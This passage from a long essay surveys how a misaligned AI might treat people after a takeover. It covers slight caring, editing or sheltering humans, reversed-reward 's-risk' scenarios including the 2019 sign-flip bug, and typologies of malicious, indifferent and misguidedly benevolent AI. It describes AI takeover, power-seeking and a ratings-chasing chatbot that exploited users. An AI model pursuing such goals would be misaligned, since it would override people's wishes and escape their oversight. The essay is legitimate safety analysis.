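Christiano answered that if ordinary people tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it, they would try something else. He said that respecting preferences usually includes respecting autonomy, so a helper wouldn't need a theory of what the creatures would ideally want to avoid doing something they considered as bad as death. Soares said he was less worried about creatures that disliked the help than about creatures that accepted every step and ended up somewhere they would have rejected at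 the start. He noted that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. A third participant thought a helper who feared this could give the creatures no new powers.

The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred, and he said the argument plausibly supported a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Christiano found it entirely plausible that an AI would care about people in a way that conflicts with what they want. Both therefore accepted that an AI's concern for people could be distorted, and such an AI might kill fewer people than an indifferent one without harming fewer.

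### How likely a slight motive is, and what it would buy

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He put the resources given up at well under one billionth of what AIs could eventually reach. The fraction is so small because those resources would last so long. If an AI could use them for ten billion years, a month would be less than a hundred-billionth of that time.

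He guessed there was about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. That gives about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He also saw perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which lowered the 20% to about 15% and raised the overall chance to about 72%. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which improves the odds a little more and leaves roughly the 25% chance, mentioned earlier, that expansion kills a high fraction of people.

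A small motive to protect people could fail for several reasons. An impatient AI might consider even a month's delay a serious loss. If several AIs were racing for territory and could not coordinate, one that stopped to protect people might lose a substantial share to the others. Or the AI might never get around to protecting them. Greenblatt observed that people and organizations rarely do a good job of fulfilling their smallest priorities, however little those require, which is a problem for an argument that starts from human kindness. A small motive also would not stop an AI from killing people when that helped it win power.

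The 85% includes cases where the AI keeps people alive because someone else would reward it for doing so, such as aliens it expects to meet. Such an AI could be indifferent to people and keep them as goods for trade, so the figure is not an estimate of concern for people. One commenter on the notes put the total chance of even a little caring at no more than 10–15%, and only about 1% of that came from the AI's own preferences.

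The commenter reasoned that anyone who managed to give an AI sound concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all powerful AIs reliably respect what people want, and that 10% of these take over, compared with 40% of the rest. Only a fifth of the AIs in power would then be respectful ones (5% out of 25%). The effect is weaker for AIs that care about people only slightly. An AI willing to use a billionth of its resources for people wants the rest for other things, so it has almost as much reason to take over as an indifferent one.

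What a slight motive would achieve depends on what exactly the AI wants to preserve.

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's guess at the cost |
|---|---|
| People's minds, copied into computers | About one trillionth of its resources, possibly less |
| People's bodies | More than copied minds, less than the whole Earth |
| Earth's environment as well | Probably less than one billionth |

Greenblatt noted that an AI with an extremely small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. If its only goal for people is their survival, it has no reason to preserve the oceans. A sealed shelter with air, food and medicine would satisfy that goal completely, and the destruction outside would not conflict with it. Williamson's humanoids confine people because freedom is dangerous, whereas this AI would do it because maintaining a shelter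 takes fewer resources than preserving a planet.

The inhabitants of the shelter would count as survivors in Greenblatt's estimates. Most of them would presumably want the oceans back, and by his figures granting that would still take almost none of the AI's resources. An AI that cared slightly about what people wanted might well leave them the Earth, while one that cared more, but only about keeping them alive, might just give them a better shelter.

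### Keeping people but editing them

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the pessimistic case more fully in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They doubt that an AI would acquire a preference just because its training data often mentioned the idea. Picking up values from one's surroundings seems to them a human habit, perhaps connected with peer pressure. But for the sake of argument, they suppose that an AI did come to want "free people getting what they want" and devoted a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it.

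Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's other preferences to distort any care it has for people, just as people's other preferences distort their wish to preserve nature. People campaign for pandas and neglect the giant earwig. Some parasites lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. Given the technology, many people would rather alter those parasites to anesthetize their hosts or lay their eggs in plants than preserve them exactly as they are. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another part of the supplement, they suggest that an AI might find some human states of mind as abhorrent as people find those parasites, and make a new breed of humans without music or loneliness.

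An example with invented numbers shows why a low resource requirement doesn't prevent this. Suppose an AI has set aside a billionth of its resources and is deciding how to use that share. It gets up to 1 point for satisfying its concern for people, and additional points for satisfying its other preferences.

| Use of the billionth | Points from other preferences | Total if it wants people to exist | Total if it wants people to get what they want |
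|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people as they are | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Keep people but edit them | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Use it for something else | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the third column, edited people satisfy the AI's concern almost as well as unedited ones (0.9 points) and also please its other preferences. Its concern is strong enough to save people from destruction but not from editing. Doubling the resources would not help, because the AI would face the same choice again. In the last column, editing people who object to it earns only 0.1 points for concern, so the AI leaves them alone.

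That protection depends on whether the AI counts the wishes people had before the editing or the ones they have after it. If it counts the later wishes, and the editing makes people glad they were edited, the second row scores 1.5 and is again the highest. Surveying people after a system has changed them has the same weakness, but here the AI itself does the measuring.

The supplement also lists ways in which an AI could misread "free people getting what they want" even if nothing else interfered. It might grant every wish within some limit on energy and matter, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, even if people outgrew them. It might let people change, but steer the changes toward its own strange tastes. It might decide that nearly all living things count equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most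 numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these are examples and "aren't predictions". They expect an AI would never start down this path, or would take a much weirder one.

The list illustrates a distinction they consider important, between an AI that holds human values in full but gives them little weight and one that holds only fragments of those values, or versions distorted by other drives. The first kind of AI would give people a small but good future, but nothing guarantees that the second would. The list doesn't show how likely each bad reading is. An AI that learned from human writing would know that "people" doesn't usually mean nematodes, but Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether that knowledge would shape what it wants.

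The comparison with parasites is also inexact, because people want to change these insects mainly to stop the larvae from tormenting other animals, while loneliness and music don't torment the AI or anyone it protects. Dog breeding might be a closer parallel, since people who are fond of dogs have bred some of them with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. That example also supports the pessimists better, because the breeders were satisfying their own tastes.

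### Carlsmith on niceness and room for error

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has replied to both parts of this case. In an essay on how to treat agents with different values, he argues that being nice includes responding directly to what others prefer. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, whatever one thinks of their way of life. Being nice means helping them "on their own terms" when that takes little effort. Someone with this attitude would mostly leave alone peaceful creatures devoted to making paperclips, even while finding paperclips pointless.

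He contrasts this with wanting as much of some good thing as possible. A utilitarian who cared only about total happiness would have a reason to kill everyone and use their atoms for something that produced happiness more efficiently. On this account, an AI can value human happiness, beauty or health and still lack niceness, because none of those values gives weight to a person's refusal. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding that weight.

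Carlsmith's account of niceness in this sense relies on boundaries, such as those around people's bodies, homes and property, within which others should usually not meddle. He rejects the view that niceness means doing whatever anyone wants, partly because some people are sadists. He allows crossing a boundary to prevent serious harm, such as child abuse, which would cover the parasites but not the removal of music. A takeover crosses almost every boundary, so an AI that has carried one out either lacks this kind of niceness or has let something else outweigh it. Carlsmith says he is describing human niceness and not predicting that AIs will have it.

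In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he also replies that an AI can be safe with motives that don't quite match human ones. He imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", an alien concept that led to the same behavior as honesty throughout training but differs from it in some cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it meets a situation where the two concepts differ in a way that leads it to seek power. People's ideas of honesty also differ slightly, yet people can still trust one another in unfamiliar situations.

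Carlsmith expects small flaws in a system's concept to matter more when the system maximizes the concept than when it uses the concept to sort options. A slightly odd idea of a cat is usually good enough to recognize a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, but not to produce the most catlike image possible. The same contrast could apply to an AI in charge of people. Asking "Would they object to this?" before each action is a sorting task, and an imperfect idea of objection would often give the right answer. Designing the most satisfactory people is a maximizing task, so the AI would exploit every imperfection in its idea of a satisfactory person.

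This second reply is mostly about preventing a takeover rather than surviving one, because Carlsmith grants that slightly flawed goals are dangerous in an AI that optimizes the world for them. He mentions niceness as a possible exception, since a nice AI gives weight to other agents' values as well as its own, but he is sympathetic to the worry that niceness might also have to be exactly right. He admits that an AI could find a way around any rule meant to restrain it, and calls relying on powerful AIs with alien motives "extremely scary".

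### Evidence that would help

No experiment can show how an AI would treat people after taking over the world, but researchers could test some of the points in dispute. The most direct test would give a model power over simulated weaker agents whose wishes differ from its own and from ordinary human ones. If the model cared about their wishes, it would ask what they wanted and accept a refusal, even when doing so set back its own goals slightly. If it had only learned how to treat humans politely, it might redesign the agents to suit itself. The agents should sometimes want things that people find dull or ugly, since tolerating attractive preferences would be weak evidence that the model cares.

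Christiano's remark about training suggests another experiment. Researchers could train some copies of a model on tasks where consideration for others doesn't lower the score, and other copies on tasks where it does, then compare how much consideration remains in each group. If slight consideration disappeared even in the first group, that would be strong evidence against his view. If it survived in the second, the argument he found compelling would be much weaker.

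Carlsmith recommends studying how models behave in situations unlike their training and searching for cases where they go wrong. He thinks a similar search among early humans would have revealed that they wanted things that usually led to descendants, rather than descendants for their own sake. He also suggests keeping some of these tests out of training, so that a model can't just learn to pass them. He argues that anyone who treats bad behavior in new situations as evidence that alignment is difficult should treat good behavior there as evidence that it is easier.

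Good behavior is weaker evidence about how an AI cares about people than about most other questions, because developers reward models for seeming kind. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, it also says little about what a superintelligence would do with far more options. Methods for examining a model's internal workings might help if they showed whether other agents' wishes influence its decisions or only its wording. Even then, researchers would not know whether the concern would survive after the AI reflected on its values and rewrote itself.

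### The three questions

A goal of keeping people alive is about people, and so is a goal of giving them what they want. It is less clear whether a goal is about people if the AI accepts substitutes for them. An AI satisfied with edited descendants still needs people to start from, but one satisfied with an optimized imitation can make it from scratch and needs people no more than the machine that builds tiny smiling faces does.

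The AI with the shelter could meet its goal without harming anyone, and it would not object to leaving people the oceans if it lost nothing by doing so. The AI that edits people has a concern for them that doesn't require changing them, but its other preferences do. It could be fully satisfied without harm only if people happened to want the changes it wanted.

These AIs would do several kinds of harm. The loss of the oceans is incidental, and any killing during the takeover is instrumental. If a person ruins their life with a wish the AI granted, that harm is also incidental, because the AI wanted only to grant the wish. Removing someone's capacity for loneliness or music is part of the state the AI aims at. For the AI in the table, this harm takes two preferences together. Its concern for people keeps them in existence, and its other tastes determine what they become.

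## Near misses that could be worse than extinction

An AI that cares slightly about people might keep them alive when an indifferent AI would not, but that helps them only if their lives are worth living. An AI that wants only energy may kill everyone, and then it can't harm them further. But an AI that wants people to be in a particular state has a reason to keep them in existence, and may create many more of them. If that state is miserable, the AI causes more misery the better it achieves its goal.

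In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls an attempt to give an AI human values a "near miss" if it gets them slightly wrong. He compares near misses with the paperclip maximizer, a stock example of an AI that is indifferent to people because its only goal is to make paperclips. He thinks it plausible that many near misses would cause much more suffering than a paperclip maximizer, because they would create many more creatures of the kind people sympathize with.

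### When an error reverses a value

Tomasik's simplest case is SignFlip. Engineers give an AI a perfect description of human values, *V*, and tell it to maximize *V*. An error then puts a minus sign in front of *V*, so the AI tries to minimize *V*. The engineers' precision makes the outcome worse, because the AI can use every detail they included about what people dread. An AI with only a vague idea of suffering would know less about what to produce.

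He gives a human example of a small error that reverses a message. In 2016 John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email claiming that hackers had tried to get into his account. A member of the campaign's IT staff meant to call the email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the people who had sent the email got into the account. Either a correct reply or an unintelligible one would have prevented this.

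Simple algebra shows why promoting a value can backfire. Suppose an AI aims to reduce the suffering of humans (*H*) and insects (*I*), and gives insects a weight of *w*.

Intended goal: *U* = −*H* − *wI*

Goal after the error: −*U* = *H* + *wI*

If the designers ignore insects, *w* is zero, and the AI with the reversed goal gains nothing by making insects suffer. If campaigners persuade the designers to include insects, *w* is positive, and each unit of insect suffering raises the reversed AI's score by *w*. The campaign would help insects if the AI worked properly, but it would give the reversed AI a reason to fill the universe with suffering insects.

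Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how much worse things could get. Tomasik supposes, purely for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. If the default amount is 1 unit, the maximum is 1,000,000. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most 1 unit if it works, but adds 999,999 if its goal is reversed. If the probability of a reversal is *p*, the expected reduction in suffering is at most (1 − *p*) − 999,999*p*, or 1 − 1,000,000*p*.

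| Chance of a reversal | Expected change in suffering |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | −0.9 units |
| 1 in 1 million | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | +9 units |
| 1 in 30,000 | +32 units |

Giving an AI the goal of happiness doesn't carry the same risk. If that were its only goal and the goal were reversed, the AI would try to prevent happiness, perhaps by killing everyone, but it would have no reason to cause suffering. Most futures contain very little happiness compared with what is possible, so preventing it would not make them much worse.

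Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects this concern does good among people who might study such problems, but is less sure about trying to specify it in an AI.

### When the minds are slightly wrong

In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, and it pursues that goal rather than its reverse. But its concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds abnormal brains that may suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This could be worse than extinction, which would leave no minds to suffer, because the AI fills the universe with these brains.

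The AI in SignFlip optimizes for suffering, so it would use all its resources to make suffering as intense and widespread as it could. In MisconfiguredMinds, according to Tomasik, the suffering is only incidental. The AI there has no reason to make an anxious mind more anxious, so the same resources would produce far less suffering. The total could still be enormous, because that AI makes as many minds as it can.

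An AI that cared about more kinds of creature could also make this outcome worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by this crude measure an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computation needed for one person. Anyone who values a cow at more than a twenty-eighth of a human would therefore count more suffering in a universe of misconfigured cows than in one of misconfigured people.

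The safest goal therefore depends on which error occurs. Valuing only happiness is relatively safe if the goal's sign might flip, but it gives an AI a strong reason to mass-produce minds that might be faulty. An AI that cared only about preventing suffering wouldn't create those minds, but a sign error would make it maximize suffering.

Near misses may not be worse than indifference overall. Tomasik points out that the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid causing the worst agonies, such as torture. A paperclip maximizer would have no such values to restrain it, and might simulate people or animals in unbearable pain if that helped it make paperclips. Indifference is therefore safer only if the AI has no use for suffering minds. Tomasik thinks SignFlip and more realistic errors like it could be bad enough to make near misses the greater danger, even if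 such errors are very unlikely. He says he doesn't know enough to hold a firm opinion.

### Incidental, agential or natural suffering

Baumann's division of suffering into incidental, agential and natural, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, is meant for outcomes on this scale. He calls them s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering) and reserves the term for suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's. An agent that causes incidental suffering either doesn't care about it or won't make the trade-offs needed to avoid it. This might happen if an economy used something like factory farming on a far larger scale.

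The types classify suffering by its cause, not by what it is like for the victims. The suffering of wild animals on other planets would count as natural if the animals had evolved there, but as incidental if people had introduced them.

SignFlip is agential because the AI aims at suffering, even though its designers wanted the opposite. The AI would act much like a sadist, but it needn't feel hatred or take pleasure in pain.

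MisconfiguredMinds is harder to classify. Tomasik calls the suffering "incidental", but the AI doesn't fit Baumann's description of an agent that causes incidental suffering, because it isn't indifferent to the condition of the minds it makes and isn't accepting their misery to save resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses the same three types but puts near misses under agential risks. Its examples include almost the same AI, one that cares about minds but has a flawed idea of happiness, and so "could intentionally maximize the number of minds in states of suffering".

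They can differ because "intentionally" is ambiguous here. The AI intends to make a kind of mind that suffers, but it doesn't choose that kind because it suffers. Ward and colleagues' counterfactual test helps if we add details to the case. Suppose the AI would count a healthy mind as happy, but its manufacturing method introduces defects that it fails to recognize as harmful. Healthy minds would meet its goal equally well, so the suffering is incidental.

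Now suppose that the AI defines a happy mind as one that is never calm or idle, and that minds built this way are permanently anxious. Healthy minds wouldn't count as happy, so better manufacturing would not remove the suffering. "Incidental" is therefore too weak a term for the suffering, but "agential" is too strong, because the AI would be just as satisfied if these minds enjoyed themselves. The harm done by the guardian that defines safety as supervision was hard to classify for the same reason.

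### How likely such outcomes are

There are good reasons to think s-risks are very improbable. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the lack of direct evidence for them and the fact that most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future toward goals other than increasing suffering. Baumann describes his scenarios as informed guesses and warns that people tend to overestimate how representative an example is when it comes easily to mind.

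Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the source of the cosmic-ray version of SignFlip, calls an outcome "hyperexistential" if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and making paperclips. Few goals seem to lead to such outcomes, because most simple goals would lead an AI only to kill people. To do worse, an AI has to aim for or identify particular terrible states of the world.

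Designers don't choose an AI's goals at random, which is the main reason to think the probability that it seeks suffering is above chance. Most possible goals ignore suffering, but training that almost succeeds produces an AI whose goals give suffering great weight. A small further error could then make the AI seek it. Alignment work could raise the risk in this way, but the argument doesn't establish by how much.

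A reversal has already happened on a small scale at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a language model to continue stories in ways that people rated as positive. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same error also flipped the sign of a penalty meant to keep the writing natural. Training therefore pushed the model toward text that people would rate low, while keeping it fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

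In an online discussion of this bug, *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant considered an AI that starts with no knowledge and trains on a reversed goal. They thought it would most likely fail to learn at all, and put the chance that it would kill everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million. Another participant would have put the chance of such a catastrophe at roughly 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, but cut that estimate about tenfold after hearing a similar argument. On Tomasik's illustrative numbers, the two participants' estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. We can't use them to decide whether the concern is worth including, because neither is a measurement.

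The more confident participant thought a sign error could be dangerous if designers inserted a goal into an AI that already knew a great deal and would interpret the goal literally, but seriously doubted that AI would develop that way. Modern language models are somewhere between the two designs. They learn much about the world before reward training begins, but that training changes them gradually, which gives people a chance to notice bad behavior. The OpenAI case shows that this helps only if someone is watching.

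In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two reward models (also called preference models) on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single subject, medicine or finance, with the labels reversed so that harmful advice counted as better. One of the models never preferred the harmful answer in the test pairs before this training, but afterwards it did so in 86% to 97% of pairs from seven subjects outside its training. Its overall score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points, so a developer who checked only that score could have missed the change.

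This result is still far from SignFlip. The researchers reversed the labels on purpose, and the harmful answers were plausible bad advice, not the worst outcomes imaginable. The model's preference also did not fully reverse. Before training, it preferred sound advice by an average of 37 points on its own scale, and afterward it preferred harmful advice by only 3 or 4. On broader, open-ended questions, it chose the harmful answer only 17% or 37% of the time, depending on the training subject.

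### Keeping the worst outcomes out of the goal

Arbital discusses a safeguard in which the AI's goal would include, besides human values, an extreme aversion to something trivial, such as a piece of paper with a particular code written on it. If the sign of this goal flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. But a properly working AI would realize that its own aversion was the only thing making these pieces of paper likely to exist, and would have a reason to remove the aversion from its successors.

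The page recommends that early AIs do limited tasks without a full description of human values. People labeling examples for such an AI could give death and fates worse than death the same label. A sign error would then be less likely to lead the AI to the worst outcomes, because it would have no description of them. One commenter objected that this AI wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die, and would be indifferent if it had to choose between extinction and something worse. Another doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they want to avoid.

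This advice conflicts with a natural response to perverse instantiation, which is to give the AI a fuller account of what people care about. Tomasik pictures the risk of a near miss as a curve that is close to zero if nobody works on alignment, zero if alignment is perfect, and highest somewhere in between. Nobody knows where the peak is or whether current research has passed it. Alignment work could also have effects that the curve leaves out, such as preventing suffering from wars between AIs or from simulations they run. The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that such work is unlikely to be a robust way to reduce s-risks, though it can prevent some of them.

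The center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* proposes studying how malicious traits, including sadism and spite, emerge in language models. It says that misaligned AIs that are indifferent to people would be preferable to actively malicious ones, and that no particular path to catastrophe seems especially likely.

### The three questions

Both goals are about people, or at least beings with minds. The AI in SignFlip would prefer a miserable universe to an empty one, and an empty one to a happy one, so it has a reason to keep people alive and create more. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds needs minds but not the people now living, and might replace them with minds that take fewer resources to run.

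The AI in SignFlip could never achieve its goal without harm, because harm raises its score. The other AI could achieve its goal harmlessly by building healthy minds, unless only anxious minds satisfy its idea of happiness.

The harm in SignFlip is terminal, even though it comes from a mistake rather than anyone's cruelty. In MisconfiguredMinds, the harm is incidental if healthy minds would have satisfied the AI equally well. If only suffering minds would have satisfied it, the harm is part of the state it aims at.

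## Malice, indifference and misguided benevolence as another way to sort

The AI in SignFlip aims to make minds suffer, the AI in MisconfiguredMinds aims to make them happy, and a paperclip maximizer has no goal for them. All three could create suffering, but they differ in what is roughly their attitude to people. One can sort dangerous AIs by this attitude instead of by the role harm plays in their plans.

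In this classification, an AI is malicious if it values harm to people as a final goal, and indifferent if its final goal does not refer to people. Its benevolence is misguided if it values some state of people under a wrong description, as the guardian does when it defines safety as supervision, and reaching that state harms them. A misguided AI would be just as satisfied if that state turned out to be good for people, whereas a malicious AI would then want a different state.

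These definitions depend on final goals, so kind treatment doesn't prove a benevolent attitude. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Joshua Fox's distinction between axiomatic benevolence and instrumental benevolence, which arises when others can monitor, punish and reward an agent. An AI that treats people well only because they can punish it counts as indifferent here, and people may be unable to punish a superintelligence. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, argue that a highly intelligent AI is unlikely to value human welfare for its own sake unless its designers deliberately make it do so.

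### Writers who drew parts of the contrast

The three-part label combines, for convenience, contrasts that several writers drew separately. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worried that designers might fail to give a superintelligence the goal of philanthropy. He described two very different results, a world that a machine has turned into paperclip factories and a "false utopia" that people might at first find desirable although it has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, adds malice, remarking that the idea of a malevolent superintelligence, or at least a callously indifferent one, is not obviously incoherent.

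All three attitudes appear in Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), but they are scattered because his eight categories are based on how and when an AI became dangerous. He mentions goals that lead to "complete disregard for human safety", and AIs that protect humanity like overly "strict parents". He thinks the most dangerous kind of AI, and the hardest to defend against, is one that someone has deliberately made malevolent.

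Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to separating malice, indifference and misguided benevolence. It has neighboring columns for AI that is not aligned with human values (a paperclip maximizer), AI that misinterprets them (a smile maximizer) and AI that serves malevolent people (an "evil AI"). It also has a section on how benevolent AI could fail, for example by redesigning people's brains to make them happier and more controllable.

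The smile maximizer, however, shows that "benevolent" can describe either an AI or its makers. Turchin and Denkenberger expect this AI to cover the universe with printed smiles and ignore human existence, but they list it among the failures of benevolent AI because people built it to increase happiness. If printed smiles satisfy its goal, the AI is indifferent under the definitions above, even if its makers were kind. It would be misguidedly benevolent only if its goal required the smiles to belong to people.

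### Why "indifference, not malevolence" is too simple

Many introductions to AI risk tell readers to worry about indifference instead of malice. Eden (2016) uses the heading "The risks of AI arise from indifference, *not* malevolence" in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a report for policymakers. He wanted to separate serious arguments from films such as *Terminator*, and the heading is useful for that.

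But Eden then stretches "indifference" to cover a well-meaning AI that is ignorant of core human values such as freedom and autonomy. He says such an AI might conclude that putting everyone on hallucinogenic drugs is best for humanity. If "indifferent" describes both this AI and one that has no goals for people, readers can infer only that neither is hostile. Sorting by attitude puts the well-meaning AI in its own category.

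The distinction affects what people should do. If an AI ignores humanity, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest persuading it that preserving people has some small positive value. That might save people from an AI whose only goal is to get energy. It wouldn't help with Soares's happiness AI, which already has reason to keep people alive but needs a different idea of happiness. It could make things worse with a malicious AI, whose goals may include keeping its victims alive.

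Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the more careful claim that *some* mechanisms of dangerous behavior don't require malevolence, which leaves room for both misguided benevolence and deliberate malice. Broad catalogs of risk often don't separate these attitudes. *The AI risk repository* (2024) has a subcategory for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, which would include a sadistic AI, a paperclip maximizer and an overprotective guardian. Its compilers once split the subcategory, but to separate dangerous capabilities from misaligned behavior.

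### Objections to sorting by attitude

Words for attitudes may make readers imagine feelings that an AI lacks. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that talk of desire, fear or resentment can hide the causes of dangerous behavior, because it makes the danger seem to depend on human-like hostility. They prefer to ask how a system selects its actions, what it can do and which safeguards are in place.

A defender of the typology can reply that an AI doesn't need feelings to be classified, since the typology defines each attitude by the content of a goal. The AI in SignFlip is malicious in this sense because of a misplaced minus sign. Researchers can also look for such goals in behavior, as Ward and colleagues do for intentions. This is a good reply for systems that have goals, but it doesn't help classify systems that don't. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the reward in training, the instructions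 in use and the objective that best describes a system's behavior may all differ. If GPT-4o had a habit of flattering people but no goal behind it, there is no answer to whether it was benevolent or indifferent.

The word "benevolence" may also be too generous. A feed that ranks posts by expected replies maximizes a measure of people's behavior, but nobody would call a person benevolent for wanting as many replies as possible. *Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) more cautiously describes objectives that "seem benevolent". Özkural thinks predictions of AI doom are scientifically implausible, but he finds that such objectives may still pose significant risk.

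The name "misguided benevolence" is easier to defend when the AI's goal is happiness or safety, which are at least parts of a good life, than when it is approval or attention. One can argue that "misguided" already warns readers not to expect any good from the AI, and that the definition decides what belongs in the category, whatever its name. But a person who constantly seeks approval or attention is vain or needy, and may not wish anyone well. An AI with the same goal still values a state of people, so it belongs with the misguided guardian, but "benevolence" is the wrong word for what they share. "Distorted concern" is only slightly better. A neutral phrase such as "a wrong goal about people" would be more accurate, though harder to remember.

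Sorting by attitude is also difficult because one AI can have different attitudes toward different groups. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers a superintelligence built to serve only a select group. It could be benevolent to that group and indifferent to everyone else. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI with the wrong idea of who counts as human. The AI might count only white males as human, or it might count so many other beings that it destroys humanity as a threat to them.

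The typology can handle this by assigning the AI an attitude toward each group instead of one attitude overall. The three-way split of harm also needs to be applied to each victim separately, because a single plan can kill a guard as a means and a bystander as a side effect. An AI can also treat people differently while having the same attitude toward them. If the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained wanted only a high rating from each user, it had the same attitude toward the users it exploited as toward those it advised well.

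Disagreement about what is good for people is harder to deal with. Yampolskiy compares an AI that the Islamic State builds to enforce Sharia law with one that the West builds to enforce liberal democracy. Each might work exactly as its makers intended and still seem malevolent to the other side. One can't say that an AI values people's condition under a *wrong* description without some view of the right one. Observers who agree about what an AI is aiming at could still disagree about whether its benevolence is misguided; a hedonist, for example, might not object to the electrodes.

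The typology also leaves out how harm comes about. Eden illustrates indifference by saying that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, that hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without meaning to, and that builders would destroy an anthill to make way for a motorway. The pigs and minks are killed for their bodies, while the ants would die because their nest is in the way. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* makes the same distinction for people, who might die because an AI wants resources or because the clean air, water and stable climate they need interfere with its operations.

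An indifferent AI could block the sunlight to collect energy or use people's bodies for fuel, and people would need different defenses in each case. If it blocked the sunlight, they might survive in a heated shelter, because the AI would have no reason to look for them. A shelter would be much less useful against an AI that wanted their bodies. Someone who knew only that the AI was indifferent could not tell whether to build a shelter.

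The best reply is that an AI's attitude toward people is separate from the role of harm, which can be a means or a side effect. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI that ignores humanity and builds a Dyson sphere, an enormous structure around the Sun that captures its energy and leaves the Earth in shade. If people attacked the sphere, they write, the AI would stop being indifferent and probably sterilize the planet. Under the definitions here, it would still be indifferent, since its final goal still wouldn't be about people. But the deaths would now be a means of protecting the sphere, whereas deaths from the cold were a side effect of building it. The role of harm can change while the attitude stays the same, so the typology can't replace an account of how the harm happens.

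### When people get what they want

So far we have considered the AI's attitude, but harms can also be sorted by the attitudes of the people around it. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks from AI to society as a whole, sorts five of its six types of risk by what a technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions.

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, argues that it can be a mistake to look for a single party whose values produced a disaster. She starts from a common division of disasters into misuse, where the people involved wanted the bad outcome; misalignment, where the AI wanted it and its human creators didn't; and accidents, where nobody in power wanted it but it happened through error.

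Her example is Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. It would turn a struggling business into a thriving one and change his life. He suspects that if companies keep buying such systems, the AIs will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys one anyway, much as firms use gasoline vehicles even when people at those firms expect climate change to be a catastrophe. The AIs gradually accumulate resources and influence. They only want certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually spend the universe's resources on a host of thriving 21st-century companies, leaving a worthless future.

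This is misalignment, because the strange values that win are the AIs' own. It also looks like misuse, because Bob knowingly preferred this outcome to a long and glorious human future in which his business did less well. Legislators or the technology's makers may have left the decision to people like Bob by accident. Grace concludes that Bob and the AI "chose it together". The technology created an option that was better for both of them and worse for the rest of the world.

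Sorting by attitude doesn't identify a single culprit either. The AI is indifferent, assuming that a business can succeed in name without people. Bob isn't malicious and may regret what will happen, but he gives it too little weight to change his decision. Nobody has misunderstood what is good for Bob, because he does benefit. The people who lose come later and had no part in the bargain.

Turchin and Denkenberger accept that several errors usually combine to cause an accident, but say that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should concentrate on it. That advice suits a car that fails to recognize pedestrians, but not Bob's case, because his competitors could still buy the AI if he refused it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same competitive pressure among developers, firms and states that value safety but fear falling behind. Legislators and the AI's makers have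 the best chance of preventing the outcome because they could change the choice facing every business at once, even if their attitudes are no worse than Bob's.

An agent can have an attitude that contributes to a disaster without being at fault. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an unfriendly AI that threatens to release a deadly virus unless a friendly AI gives in to it. The threat can work only because the friendly AI cares about people, but few would blame it for caring. Bob is easier to blame because he foresaw the harm and accepted it for his own benefit.

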